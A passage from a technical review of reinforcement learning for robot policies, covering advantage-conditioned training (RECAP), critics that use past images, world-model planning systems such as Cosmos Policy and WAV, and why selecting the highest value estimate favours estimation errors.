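The critic has the same design as the policy but uses a smaller vision-language model, with 670 million parameters. It outputs a probability for each of 201 possible returns. Suppose that the longest attempt at folding a shirt lasts 10,000 steps, so success in 2,000 more steps has a value of −0.2, and that failure has a value of −1. If a half-folded shirt leads to success in 2,000 more steps three times in four, and otherwise to failure, a good critic puts 75% of the probability near −0.2 and 25% near −1. RECAP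 uses only the mean, −0.4. A shirt that the robot is certain to finish in 4,000 steps has the same mean, so RECAP does not distinguish a risk of failure from a slow but certain success.

The formula from the first section then converts the critic's estimates into an advantage for each recorded action. In the practice rounds, Amin and colleagues look 50 steps ahead, which is one second at the arms' control rate. If the value rises from −0.400 to −0.392 in that second, the advantage is −0.005 + 0.008 = +0.003, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. This advantage is a small difference between much larger numbers, so an error of 0.01 in either estimate could make it negative.

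During pre-training, the team calculates the advantage more crudely, as the observed return to the end of the episode minus the critic's estimate at the start. This requires calling the critic once instead of twice, but it is noisier because a good grasp gets a low advantage if something goes wrong minutes later. The team found that it worked well with large amounts of data from diverse tasks.

Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The team sets the threshold separately for each task, so that about 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive in pre-training and about 40% of the robot's own attempts in the practice rounds. (The main text instead puts the pre-training threshold at the 30th percentile of the predicted values, which need not give the same share.) For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10%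 counts as positive, because demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. A positive label therefore means that an action ranks high among the recordings for its task, so even a round of poor attempts would contain positive actions.

Human corrections are an exception. When an operator takes over to fix the robot's mistake, Amin and colleagues give the recorded actions a positive label regardless of the critic's estimate. They chose this rule while acknowledging that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over mid-task can be disruptive.

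The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, including the bad ones, each with its label. The label comes just before the action in the training sequence, so it affects only how the robot moves, not how the model divides the task into steps. When the policy runs on the robot, the label is always "positive". The critic adds roughly 5 to 10% to the training time but does not slow the policy's decisions.

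### Why the positive label can improve the policy

Let π_ref be the behaviour that produced the data, a mixture of people and earlier policies, and let I be the event that an action counts as an improvement. Define a new policy that reweights the old one by the probability of improvement:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\; p(I \mid o, a)^{\beta}$$

Here o is the observation, and β sets how strongly improvement counts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of improvement is

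$$p(I \mid o, a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)\; p(I \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$$

The factor p(I | o) is the same for every action, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. At β = 1 the old policy cancels as well:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)$$

The right-hand side is the distribution of recorded actions with a positive label. The network has learned this distribution by imitating labelled data, so nobody has to compute the probability of improvement for a new action.

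This example uses invented numbers for three ways of grasping a mug. The advantages are measured in steps saved, and their average over the recorded actions is necessarily zero.

| Grasp | Advantage | Share of recorded actions | Chance of a positive label | New share, β = 1 | New share, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the body | −4 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| By the rim | 0 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
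| By the handle | +10 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

At β = 1 the robot takes the mug by the handle in 45% of cases instead of 20%, and the average advantage rises from 0 to 3.5 steps. The average can't fall if the chance of a positive label rises with the advantage, because the reweighting then moves probability towards better actions. If this holds in every situation the new policy reaches, its expected return is at least as high as π_ref's.

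That guarantee assumes that the advantages are correct, that one observation contains everything relevant to the outcome, and that the network reproduces the reweighted distribution exactly, even in situations with little data. It also assumes that labels depend on the advantage. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, and the rule for human corrections is designed to break the last one.

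The guarantee is also relative to the whole mixture of people and old policies, so a new policy can beat that average and still be worse than the previous round's policy. In box assembly, the number of boxes completed per hour did fall after the first round before rising in the second.

Values of β above 1 strengthen the preference further. The program runs the policy's denoising with and without the label and amplifies the difference. Amin and colleagues report that high values can push actions toward the limits of what the policy has learned and make the arm move too aggressively. They rely mainly on the threshold and set β between 1.5 and 2.5 where this helps.

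### Two other ways to use the advantages

*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) also trains by imitation, but weights each recorded action by $e^{A/\beta}$. With β at 5 steps, the handle grasp in the table gets a weight of 7.4 and the grasp around the body 0.45, so one example of the handle grasp counts as much as 16 of the body grasp. Most of the low-scoring data therefore has little influence, whereas RECAP uses those recordings to teach the policy what "negative" means.

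*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage, lowers that of actions with a negative one, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. It needs the probability the policy assigns to each action, which flow-matching policies like π\*0.6 do not readily provide, so the π\*0.6 paper uses an approximation. PPO also works best when trained on attempts by the current policy, and real robots cannot make new attempts every few updates.

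Amin's team compared the three methods at folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data. AWR and PPO both fell far short of RECAP in garments per hour and struggled to improve on the policy trained by imitation. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower movements. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update, and with that limit it learned little. The comparison isn't quite even, because AWR and PPO started from the ordinary π0.6, while RECAP started from a model that had already learned to use advantage labels in pre-training.

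Both alternatives, PPO and AWR, did better in *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026). In the simulator ManiSkill, where new attempts are easy to collect, PPO raised the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, from 28% to 98% on familiar scenes. On a real arm, AWR raised the same model's successes from 95 to 167 in 350 attempts. Amin's result is therefore good evidence for RECAP with a large flow-matching policy and old data, but it does not show that PPO and AWR fail in general.

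### Results on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes

Amin's team tested RECAP on a pair of stationary arms with three cameras. Their main measure was *throughput*, the number of successful attempts per hour. The table compares the final policies with policies that had the same pre-training but then only imitated demonstrations, except where it describes changes between rounds.

| Task and time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
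|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 autonomous per round, two rounds | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Diverse laundry, 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso, 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections, one round | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
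| Box assembly, 600 s | 600 autonomous, 360 with corrections per round, two rounds | Throughput doubled in the second round; about 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up, 200 s | 600 per round, two rounds | 97% success |

The diverse laundry policy learned to fold eleven types of item, but it was measured only on button-up shirts, one of the hardest. It was the only policy whose success rate stayed below 90%.

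Most of the doubling in throughput must have come from shorter attempts. If RECAP halved the failures at making espresso and reached about 90% success, the earlier policy succeeded about 80% of the time, and the higher success rate alone would raise throughput by only an eighth. One would expect shorter attempts from a reward that subtracts a point for every step.

The 97% result comes from an experiment on removing one mistake. The team laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of practice, the new policy nearly always folded it correctly. The paper presents this as learning without human corrections. However, the appendix of Amin and colleagues' 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. The team may have recorded the corrections without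 using them, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the success rate is better supported than the claim that autonomous practice was sufficient. The T-shirts and shorts task is stronger evidence for that claim because, according to both descriptions, it used no corrections.

In all these measurements, the robots practised and took the test in the same setting. The results show how much a policy improves at a job by practising it, but give little evidence of how it would perform in a different kitchen or factory. In longer runs by Amin's team, one robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs show endurance but not what RECAP contributed, because the team did not run the earlier policy under the same conditions.

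Practice also requires considerable labour and computing. People label the outcomes, reset the scene after each attempt and step in to correct mistakes. Each round of training took about 200 processor-hours on average, and up to 520, on Nvidia H100s. The robot's own attempts were worth this effort on T-shirts and shorts, where training only on demonstrations and corrections gave worse results.

### A smaller test by another group

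Fei and colleagues also ran RECAP on a single WidowX arm, with π0.5 as the policy and a critic of 270 million parameters. They tested seven tasks, including folding a towel, clearing a stovetop and picking sushi from a moving belt. Each task had 100 demonstrations, followed by eight rounds of 50 attempts.

Across seven tasks with 50 test attempts each, the policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 152 of 350 attempts (43%), and the policy trained with RECAP succeeded in 220 (63%). Success increased on every task, most on the stovetop, where it rose from 4 to 27 out of 50. RECAP was the rival method in this paper, so the group had no reason to exaggerate its benefit. The policy, critic and robot all differ from Amin's, so the experiment is not an exact reproduction, but it suggests that the method also works on a smaller scale.

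The study does not show how much of the gain comes from the value estimates. The RECAP policy had 400 extra attempts per task to learn from, and Fei's team did not test a policy that simply imitated the successful ones.

### What a single image leaves out

The critic in RECAP estimates the value from the camera images and joint positions at one moment. Amin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in a footnote that one observation does not generally contain everything relevant to the outcome, and they call relying on one a common simplification.

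The problem is clearest with moving objects. 机器之心's *给机器人一个会预测未来的Critic，VLA强化学习直接起飞* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes an arm reaching for sushi on a turntable. In a still image, a gripper about to close on the sushi looks almost the same as one that has just missed its chance. If half of such images in the data come from catches and half from misses, the best estimate from one image is a 50% chance of success, which is too low for the catches and too high for the misses. More data won't help, because a single image doesn't show which case it is.

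A wrong estimate at one end of the one-second window changes the label. Suppose the critic gives 0.4 to one image and 0.5 to the image a second later, in which the gripper is moving away from the sushi. The estimated advantage is positive, so the policy learns to repeat a movement that lost the sushi.

Stationary objects can cause the same problem. A gripper close to a stovetop may be wiping it or stuck against it. According to 机器之心, in the real-robot experiments, critics that used single images tended to give a high value to any position near the surface, and the arm repeatedly pushed against it.

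### Critics that use past images

*Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a critic gains from recent images. In one task, the robots had to pick up a circuit board, turn it and insert a chip into a slot with millimetre precision. In the other, they had to take apart a structure of blocks and sort the pieces onto plates of matching colour. The data included 240 hours of mixed-quality recordings.

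Their network outputs a progress estimate between 0 and 1, not a value as the first section defines it. The team labelled each action as low, neutral or high quality according to how this estimate rises or falls over the next fraction of a second or more. The policy receives the label as text, as in RECAP. The team trained three versions of the estimator with different amounts of history, and a policy from each.

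| Past images | Correct order of task stages | Response to errors | Success, chip insertion | Success, block disassembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| 30 | 95.1% | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

The third column gives the estimate's largest drop below its expected course during a mistake. All three versions put the stages of the task in the right order about equally often, but the version with five images had the largest drop, and its policy succeeded most often. Liu and colleagues similarly found in their benchmark that value models could track forward progress accurately but still detect setbacks poorly. A test that only checks whether the estimate rises during successful attempts would therefore miss the differences that seem to matter for training.

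The evidence for this link is only suggestive because it comes from three estimators. The success rates are even-numbered percentages, which would fit 50 attempts each. If that is the number of attempts, the version with five images leads by about two standard errors on each task. Chance is a less likely explanation because the lead appears on both tasks.

Xia's team then let the robots practise. They kept the main policy fixed and trained a small additional network to correct its actions, using the parts of the new attempts that the estimator rated highly. Three rounds of 500 attempts raised success at chip insertion from 46% to 86%. Block disassembly reached 84% after one round.

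The best threshold depended on the task. Selecting the top 30% of actions, judged over 20 images, helped with chip insertion, while the top 50%, judged over 60 images, worked better for the blocks. Strict selection removed clumsy attempts at insertion but also some ordinary grasping, and it led to more failures early in the task. RECAP's shares of 10, 30 and 40% are similar choices, and Amin's team says that a more systematic study of them would be useful.

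These experiments also cast some doubt on RECAP's rule of treating every human correction as good. Xia's team tried adding the corrected attempts to the training data without judging their quality. After one round, the policy succeeded at chip insertion 20% of the time, compared with 56% when the estimator selected the data. People typically needed two or three tries to insert the chip, and the policy also learned their hesitation. On the blocks, the unfiltered method reached 66%, close to the 70% of the strict selection. This is not a direct test of RECAP's rule, because RECAP still filters the autonomous parts of each attempt, but the results suggest that the rule is riskier for tasks in which people fumble.

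### A critic that predicts the next moment

Fei and colleagues argue that past images are not enough by themselves. A critic's training target is one number per moment, and a network can fit it by treating several images as one large picture, without learning how anything moves. Their World Critic Model (WCM) therefore has a second task. It condenses each recent image into a vector, combines these into a summary, and uses the summary both to estimate the value and to predict the vector of the next image after the robot's action. The training loss adds three terms:

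$$\mathcal{L} = (\hat{V}_t - G_t)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the error in the predicted return. The second is the error in the predicted vector z, so the summary has to contain information about motion. The third keeps the vectors spread out, because otherwise the network could make its predictions trivially correct by giving every image the same vector. The model needs little data. The code page of *WCM* shows value curves for a stovetop-clearing task, produced by a critic that was trained in about 15 minutes on 125 real episodes.

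In simulation, Fei's team tried one to five images, with and without the prediction task. Without the task, extra images did not reliably help and sometimes lowered success. With it, three images worked best on average. The team tentatively suggests that two images show an object's speed and three show its acceleration, and that their tasks require nothing more.

The next table shows success rates in ManiSkill for policies trained with an ordinary critic and policies trained with WCM. The changed scenes differ from the training scenes in appearance, in objects and instructions, or in execution conditions.

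| Policy | Familiar scenes, ordinary critic | Familiar scenes, WCM | Changed scenes, ordinary critic | Changed scenes, WCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 78.8% | 84.4% | 39.3% | 51.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.9% | 91.9% | 49.3% | 64.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.7% | 99.0% | 77.1% | 77.9% |

The new critic made a clear difference for π0 and π0.5 in changed scenes and almost none for OpenVLA-OFT. Another recent training method, π-StepNFT, reached 50.4% with π0 in changed scenes, matching WCM within the margin of error. Press coverage emphasised a model that started with no ManiSkill training and went from 0.8% to 98.7%. Fei's team did not train the same model with an ordinary critic from that starting point, so the gain is stronger evidence for practice in simulation than for the new critic.

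On the real arm, replacing RECAP's critic with WCM raised the total for π0.5 from 220 to 255 successes in 350 attempts. With OpenVLA-OFT and AWR, the total rose from 167 to 199. These gains are too large to attribute to chance in the test attempts, although each total comes from a single trained policy. π0.5 improved more at picking up a stationary carrot (from 33 to 44 successes in 50 attempts) than at catching sushi on the moving belt (from 18 to 24), contrary to what the argument about motion would predict. The critics differ in size and design as well as in their use of past images, and the real-robot experiments did not test these differences separately.

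The two groups disagree on whether a critic needs to predict the future to benefit from past images. Xia's estimator improved with five images even though it had no prediction task. This may be because it learned from a progress target at every moment of 240 hours of recordings, while the simulated policies in Fei's experiments received only a 0 or 1 for each attempt. Neither group has tested both designs on the same data.

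## Scoring futures predicted by a world model

With a world model, a robot can also use state values to choose between candidate movements. The program samples several action chunks from the policy, and the world model predicts for each one what the cameras will show when the chunk ends. The critic estimates V for every predicted image, and the robot executes the chunk with the highest estimate. Then the program takes a new camera image and repeats the cycle, a method called *model predictive control*. Replanning limits the effect of a bad prediction because each new plan starts from the latest camera image.

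### Valuing a predicted state or valuing the action

Suppose the only reward is 1 on success, and a chunk of K steps ends before the task does. The action value of the chunk is then

$$Q(s,a) = \gamma^{K}\,\mathbb{E}[\,V(s')\,]$$

where s' is the situation after the chunk. The factor $\gamma^K$ is the same for all chunks of equal length, so a perfect Q ranks the candidates in the same order as a perfect V averaged over the situations that follow. Real estimates are imperfect, and the two methods need different data to come close.

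A Q-function has to learn the consequences of a movement from one number per example. To learn to give a low value to pinching a wet mug by the rim, it needs recordings of robots pinching wet mugs, with their outcomes. V only has to score the resulting situation, so any recording that shows a mug lying on the counter helps it learn the value of that situation, whatever movement put the mug there. The world model has to learn the physics, but it needs no success labels, and each recorded chunk gives it whole images to predict. Developers can also start from a video generator that has already learned from millions of clips how objects move.

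Predicting images before scoring them adds computing time and a second source of error. The critic in V-GPS, which scores actions directly, added 45 milliseconds for fifty candidates, whereas generating and scoring images can take seconds. V's score for an action can be accurate only if the predicted image is accurate.

Earlier systems predicted shorter sequences and needed less compute. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2023, condenses the observation into a vector and predicts how the vector changes, without generating images. It predicts only three steps ahead, sums the predicted rewards, and adds a value estimate for everything that comes later, so prediction errors have little time to build up. *DayDreamer* (2022) used predicted sequences to train a policy, again with a value estimate at the end of each short sequence. The policy controlled real robots without planning.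 A four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour, and robot arms learned to pick and place objects within hours.

### One video model for action, future and value

*Cosmos Policy*, which researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford released in January 2026, combines the policy, the world model and the critic in one network. The team started from Cosmos-Predict2, a 2-billion-parameter video generator that turns an image and a text description into a short clip. The generator works on *latent frames*, which are images compressed into small grids of numbers. During training, the developers add noise to some of the frames, and the network learns to remove it.

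The team left the network's design unchanged and inserted the robot's data as additional frames. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has eleven frames. A blank frame comes first, followed by the current joint positions, the three camera images and the action chunk. Then come the joint positions and three images at the end of the chunk, and finally the value. Since the value is a single number, the program copies it into every cell of its frame and later reads it back by averaging the cells. The network predicts future joint positions and images only for the end of the chunk.

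The choice of which frames to leave clean and which to cover with noise decides what the network learns from an example.

| Share of training examples | Clean frames | Frames to predict | Function trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Current situation | Action, future, value | Policy |
| 25% | Current situation, action | Future, value | World model |
| 25% | Current situation, action, future | Value | Value function |

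For planning, the value function is also trained with some of the clean frames hidden. It learns V(s') if it sees only the future, and Q(s, a) if it sees only the current state and the action. The comparison between the two is unusually even because both use the same network, recordings and labels.

### Planning after 648 rollouts

The team trained the first version for its real two-armed robot on 185 demonstrations, all of them successful. The lack of failures left the value function with little to distinguish, as the first section described, and also affected the world model's predictions. In one task, the robot had to open a ziploc bag by its slider and put a candy inside. When the gripper lost the slider, the world model could still predict an image in which the gripper held it, because its training data included no failed grasps.

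The developers therefore fine-tuned the network on 648 rollouts. Of these, 505 came from an earlier comparison of five policies with 101 attempts each, and 143 were new attempts at the ziploc task. During fine-tuning, 90% of each batch trained the world model and the value function, and the other 10% trained the policy. On the robot, the original checkpoint proposes actions, and the fine-tuned checkpoint predicts and scores their results. According to the paper, this split lets the fine-tuned checkpoint learn from data that the original policy collected.

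By that count, however, only 244 of the 648 rollouts came from *Cosmos Policy* itself. This hardly matters for the world model, because a slider slips in the same way whichever policy moves the gripper, but a Monte Carlo value depends on which policy acts next. The rollouts include attempts by Diffusion Policy, an older method that averaged 34 of 100 points on the robot's four tasks, while *Cosmos Policy* averaged 94. The resulting values therefore reflect both strong and weak policies, and probably underrate situations from which *Cosmos Policy* would have recovered.

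At each decision, the program samples eight action chunks. It predicts three futures for each chunk and five values for each future, which makes 120 value estimates. The search takes 4.9 seconds on eight H100 processors, compared with 0.95 seconds on one processor for the policy alone. The chosen chunk lasts two seconds, so the arm moves for less than a third of the time.

The team tested planning on a real robot with two tasks, the ziploc task and collecting scattered candies in a bowl, using starting states that were difficult or unlike the demonstrations. Planning with V(s') raised the average score by 12.5 points. Each candy in the bowl and each stage of the ziploc task counts for 20 points, so the gain was a little over half a candy or stage per attempt. The planning model's rollouts had already included both tasks.

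V(s') also had a higher overall score than Q(s, a). The developers attribute this to the world model's knowledge of how the scene changes, and suspect that Q overfitted because it had more inputs and few rollouts to learn from. Their explanation fits the difference in data needs, but the experiment gives no reason to expect V(s') to score higher with as much data as QT-Opt's Q-function had, which was more than 580,000 grasp attempts.

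### When the critic is right and the predicted image is wrong

A critic can be correct about every image and still cause the robot to choose the worse action. Suppose the mug is wet, and the policy proposes two chunks. One grasps the mug firmly around the body and lifts it slowly. The other pinches it by the rim and lifts it fast, and the mug slips 70% of the time and ends up on its side on the counter. The numbers below are invented, and V is the probability of eventual success.

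| | Firm grasp, slow lift | Rim pinch, fast lift |
|---|---|---|
| What would really happen | Mug held, still below the shelf | 30%: mug held at the shelf; 70%: mug on its side |
| Correct V for these images | 0.80 | 0.95 if held; 0.30 if on its side |
| True value of the action | 0.80 | 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.30 ≈ 0.50 |
| What the world model predicts | Mug held, still below the shelf | Mug held at the shelf, every time |
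| Score used for the choice | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The robot chooses the pinch, which lowers its chance of success by 30 percentage points. The critic would pass a check on recorded images, because it gives 0.95 to a mug held at the shelf and 0.30 to one on its side. Training the critic further would not help, because the error is in the world model. A world model trained only on successful demonstrations is likely to make this error. A Q-function trained on enough wet-mug pinches would have learned a value near 0.50 without predicting any image.

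An inexact world model can still avoid the mistake. If it predicts a slip with probability q, the average score of the pinch is 0.95 − 0.65q, which falls below 0.80 once q exceeds 23%. A model that shows the mug slipping in a third of its predictions would underestimate the probability of a slip by half, but the right action would still score higher on average.

The robot's choice also depends on how the program combines several predictions. Suppose the world model is now correct and predicts a slip 70% of the time, and the program draws three futures for each action. With an ordinary average, a single slip brings the pinch's score below 0.80, so the robot chooses wrongly only if all three futures show the mug held, which happens in 3% of cases. *Cosmos Policy* instead uses a "majority mean", which checks whether most of the estimates predict success or failure and averages only those in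 the majority. Two futures with the mug held are then enough to give the pinch a score of 0.95, and the robot chooses wrongly in 22% of cases. *Cosmos Policy* uses this rule to protect against stray errors in the value estimates, but when the estimates disagree because the outcome is uncertain, the rule removes the risk from the score.

Replanning helps after the slip, because the next camera image shows the mug on its side and the robot can pick it up. It can't help if the mug has rolled off the counter. Having more candidates also raises the chance that one looks good only because of a prediction error, as the next section discusses. Such errors also affect safety filters that rely on a world model, which a later section explains.

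### Tree search with a perfect world model

*V-VLAPS* tests its planner only in simulation and uses the same simulator as the world model. The planner's predictions of what each movement would lead to are therefore exact.

The method extends VLAPS, a planner from *Improving Pre-Trained Vision-Language-Action Policies with Model-Based Search* (2025). Whereas *Cosmos Policy* looks one chunk ahead, VLAPS builds a tree of possible futures. The root is the current situation, and each branch is an action chunk, plausible under the VLA, that leads to the simulated situation after it. The program repeatedly follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree, samples new chunks there and simulates them. It stops when it finds a simulated success or runs out of time, then executes a chunk from the root and searches again from the new situation.

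VLAPS decides which branches look promising from the VLA's preferences and from how often the search has already tried each one. If the VLA prefers a bad grasp, nothing corrects it except trying many alternatives. *V-VLAPS* adds the estimated value of the situation that a branch leads to:

$$\text{score}(a) = V(s') + \text{exploration term}(a)$$

The critic is a network with 2.4 million parameters. Its input is the summary vector that Octo, the frozen VLA, computes from the images and the instruction. The team trained it on the observed returns of Octo's own attempts, separately for each group of LIBERO tasks. The table shows success rates with ten and thirty minutes of search time per attempt.

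| LIBERO tasks | Octo alone | VLAPS, 10 min | V-VLAPS, 10 min | VLAPS, 30 min | V-VLAPS, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 37% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Spatial | 81% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Goal | 88% | 92% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Long | 38% | 77% | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| LIBERO-90 | 57% | 90% | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Average | 60.2% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

Search raised the average success rate by 27 points. The critic added nothing with ten minutes of search and 3.2 points with thirty. Each average comes from 500 attempts, so the 3.2-point gain is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Results on single tasks vary a good deal. On one object task, VLAPS fell from 8 successes in 10 to 6 when it had three times as long to search. With twenty starting states on the same task and half an hour of search, VLAPS succeeded 13 times and V-VLAPS, which adds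 the critic, succeeded 17 times. The developers note that they have not yet compared their critic with one trained on shuffled values, which would show whether the gain comes from the value estimates themselves.

Their analysis of failures suggests why the critic had no effect in the shorter searches. On the three hardest object tasks, in 13 of the 15 failures with V-VLAPS, the search used up its ten minutes before the robot first moved. All the estimated values in those searches lay between −0.01 and 0.02, so they could not separate good branches from bad ones. Octo fails most object tasks, and its failed attempts last until time runs out, so 93% of the recorded situations for these tasks had a value target of 0. The team discarded many of these situations before training, but the critic estimates how well Octo does alone. Its values will therefore still be low at the start of a task that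 Octo rarely completes, even when a search could find a solution. As a next step, the developers propose training the critic on attempts guided by the search, which would address this.

Using the method on a real robot would require a learned world model that is accurate and fast. *Cosmos Policy* takes 0.61 seconds on one H100 to produce an action chunk together with its predicted result and value, so a tree with a hundred such predictions would take about a minute per decision.

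### Searching among futures before choosing an action

The World-Value-Action (WAV) model reverses the usual order of planning by first searching for a good future and then working out the actions that would lead there. *World-Value-Action Model* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a module that generates a video of what might happen next, a value module that estimates the return of that future, and an action module that turns both results into movements.

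A video generator starts from random noise, so different noise gives different futures. WAV searches over this noise in rounds, much as QT-Opt searches over movements with the cross-entropy method. In the standard setting, it draws 30 noise samples, generates a future from each and makes five value predictions per future. It scores each future by dividing the average of its predictions by their spread, so a future valued at 0.6 with a spread of 0.05 scores 12, while one valued at 0.9 with a spread of 0.3 scores 3. It then fits a new distribution to the noise behind the best futures and draws the next round of samples from it. After three rounds, the action module produces a chunk of eight actions.

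To support this design, Li and colleagues prove that long sequences of random actions almost never form a workable plan. If half of all random actions were acceptable at each step, only about one 20-step sequence in a million would be acceptable throughout. A generator that mostly produces workable futures avoids this problem. But the proof compares the generator with uniformly random actions, so it gives little reason to prefer the generator to planners such as *Cosmos Policy*, whose candidates come from a trained policy.

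Generating the future before the action can lead the search to favour lucky outcomes. If a pinch makes a wet mug slip in 70% of cases, the generator can produce futures in which the mug slips and futures in which it stays in the grip. The search will keep the successful ones, even though the robot makes the same movement in both cases and cannot control which outcome occurs. A planner that predicts the result of a given action could account for both outcomes.

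WAV averages 98.1% on LIBERO with planning and 96.4% without it. Li's team also tested the planner's parts separately, using the same trained modules each time.

| Method at run time | Average success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| One future, no planning | 96.4% |
| Random choice among several futures | 96.7% |
| Choice by average value | 97.0% |
| Choice by value divided by spread | 97.2% |
| Three rounds of search, without the value as input | 97.1% |
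| Three rounds of search, full system | 98.1% |

Choosing by value improves on a random choice by at most half a percentage point, about one standard error with the benchmark's usual 2,000 attempts. The full search gains more, and generating three times as many futures in a single round does not match it. When the team retrained the value module with a reward only for success, instead of a detailed hand-written one, the average rose slightly to 98.4%, so the planner does not depend on careful reward design.

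Planning with three rounds takes 7.9 seconds on an A100 processor, or about one action per second. On a harder selection of the long tasks, the success rate was 70% without planning, 82% with three rounds and 80% with five. Li's team recommends the method for slow, careful manipulation.

WAV also controlled a real two-armed robot, which had to organise bowls, flatten a towel, and put an object into a drawer. WAV succeeded in 76% of 45 attempts. GE-ACT, a policy of similar size built on the same pretrained video model, succeeded in 36%. The gap is too large to be luck, but the experiment compared two complete systems, not WAV with and without planning. In simulation, the two systems did about equally well when WAV did not plan (96.4% and 96.5%). If that were also true of the real tasks, planning would explain most of the difference, but the experiment didn't test this.

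### Whether a robot needs to imagine the future while it acts

Many recent policies generate images of the future without scoring them. In a *world-action model*, a video generator predicts what will happen next, and the network uses the prediction to help choose the right movement. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fast-WAM* whether the benefit comes from generating images while acting or from learning to predict video during training. Their model learns to predict video but skips the prediction when it controls the robot. They compared it with variants of the same design on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 simulated two-arm tasks.

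| Learns to predict video in training | Generates a future at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Yes | Together with the action | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Yes | Before the action | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Fast-WAM acts without first generating an imagined future. Skipping that step lowered scores by at most one point, while leaving video prediction out of training lowered them by four to eight. On a real robot that folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, and the three versions with it performed similarly. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the variant that generates the future first.

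The ablations in *Cosmos Policy* support the same conclusion. When the robot acts without planning, it discards the predicted images, but learning to predict them still improves its success rate. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a version trained to predict both the action and the future succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 44.4% for a version trained to predict only the action.

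In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion for unfamiliar settings. They used DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings from 564 real scenes, to train both Fast-WAM and a model that generates the future before acting. They then tested both in places not in the recordings. On three real tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded in 8 of 60 attempts and the other model in 48. In simulation, their success rates were 9% and 97%. Fast-WAM sometimes moved objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right one after missing a grasp.

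The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Yuan and colleagues mostly tested conditions similar to the training data, where Kapoor and colleagues also found almost no difference. On a version of LIBERO with changed objects, positions and instructions, the gap widened to only three to seven points, depending on the training procedure. The far larger gap on DROID may therefore be partly due to how this particular design handles very diverse data. π0.5 succeeded in 65% of attempts in the same simulated scenes, so a policy can do far better than 9% there without generating images.

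Kapoor's team also found a faster way to keep the benefit. Their model, iWAM, runs the video generator once and passes its intermediate results to the action network without completing an image. It succeeded in 51 of the 60 real attempts, about as often as the model with generated futures, and its decisions in simulation took roughly a sixth of the time. Information about one specific future seems to help the robot in new places, even without a finished image of that future.

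These experiments concern futures that guide a single action, whereas a planner with a value function generates several futures to compare them. Fast-WAM's results do not show whether that comparison is worthwhile. The 12.5-point gain in *Cosmos Policy* is more direct evidence that comparing futures can help, at least on slow tasks with recorded failures to learn from. The time it takes is still a serious drawback. In the 4.9 seconds that one search takes on eight data-centre processors, Fast-WAM could make about 25 decisions on a single graphics card, each from a new camera image.

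## Why choosing the highest estimate favours estimation errors

Best-of-N selection, QT-Opt's search and planning with a world model all end with the robot executing the candidate with the highest estimate. A candidate can get the highest estimate because it is the best one or because the critic overrates it. Even a critic whose errors average out to zero will therefore tend to overrate the action that the robot executes.

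1. The critic's estimates contain errors that differ from one candidate to the next.
2. These errors are larger for actions unlike those in the training data.
3. The robot executes the candidate with the highest estimate.

Differing errors and a choice by the maximum are enough to make the winner's estimate too high on average. If the errors are also larger for unfamiliar actions, the robot chooses such actions more often than their true values justify. For estimates $\hat{Q}$ that are correct on average,

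$$\mathbb{E}[\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(s,a)] = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

which *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) derives from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages.

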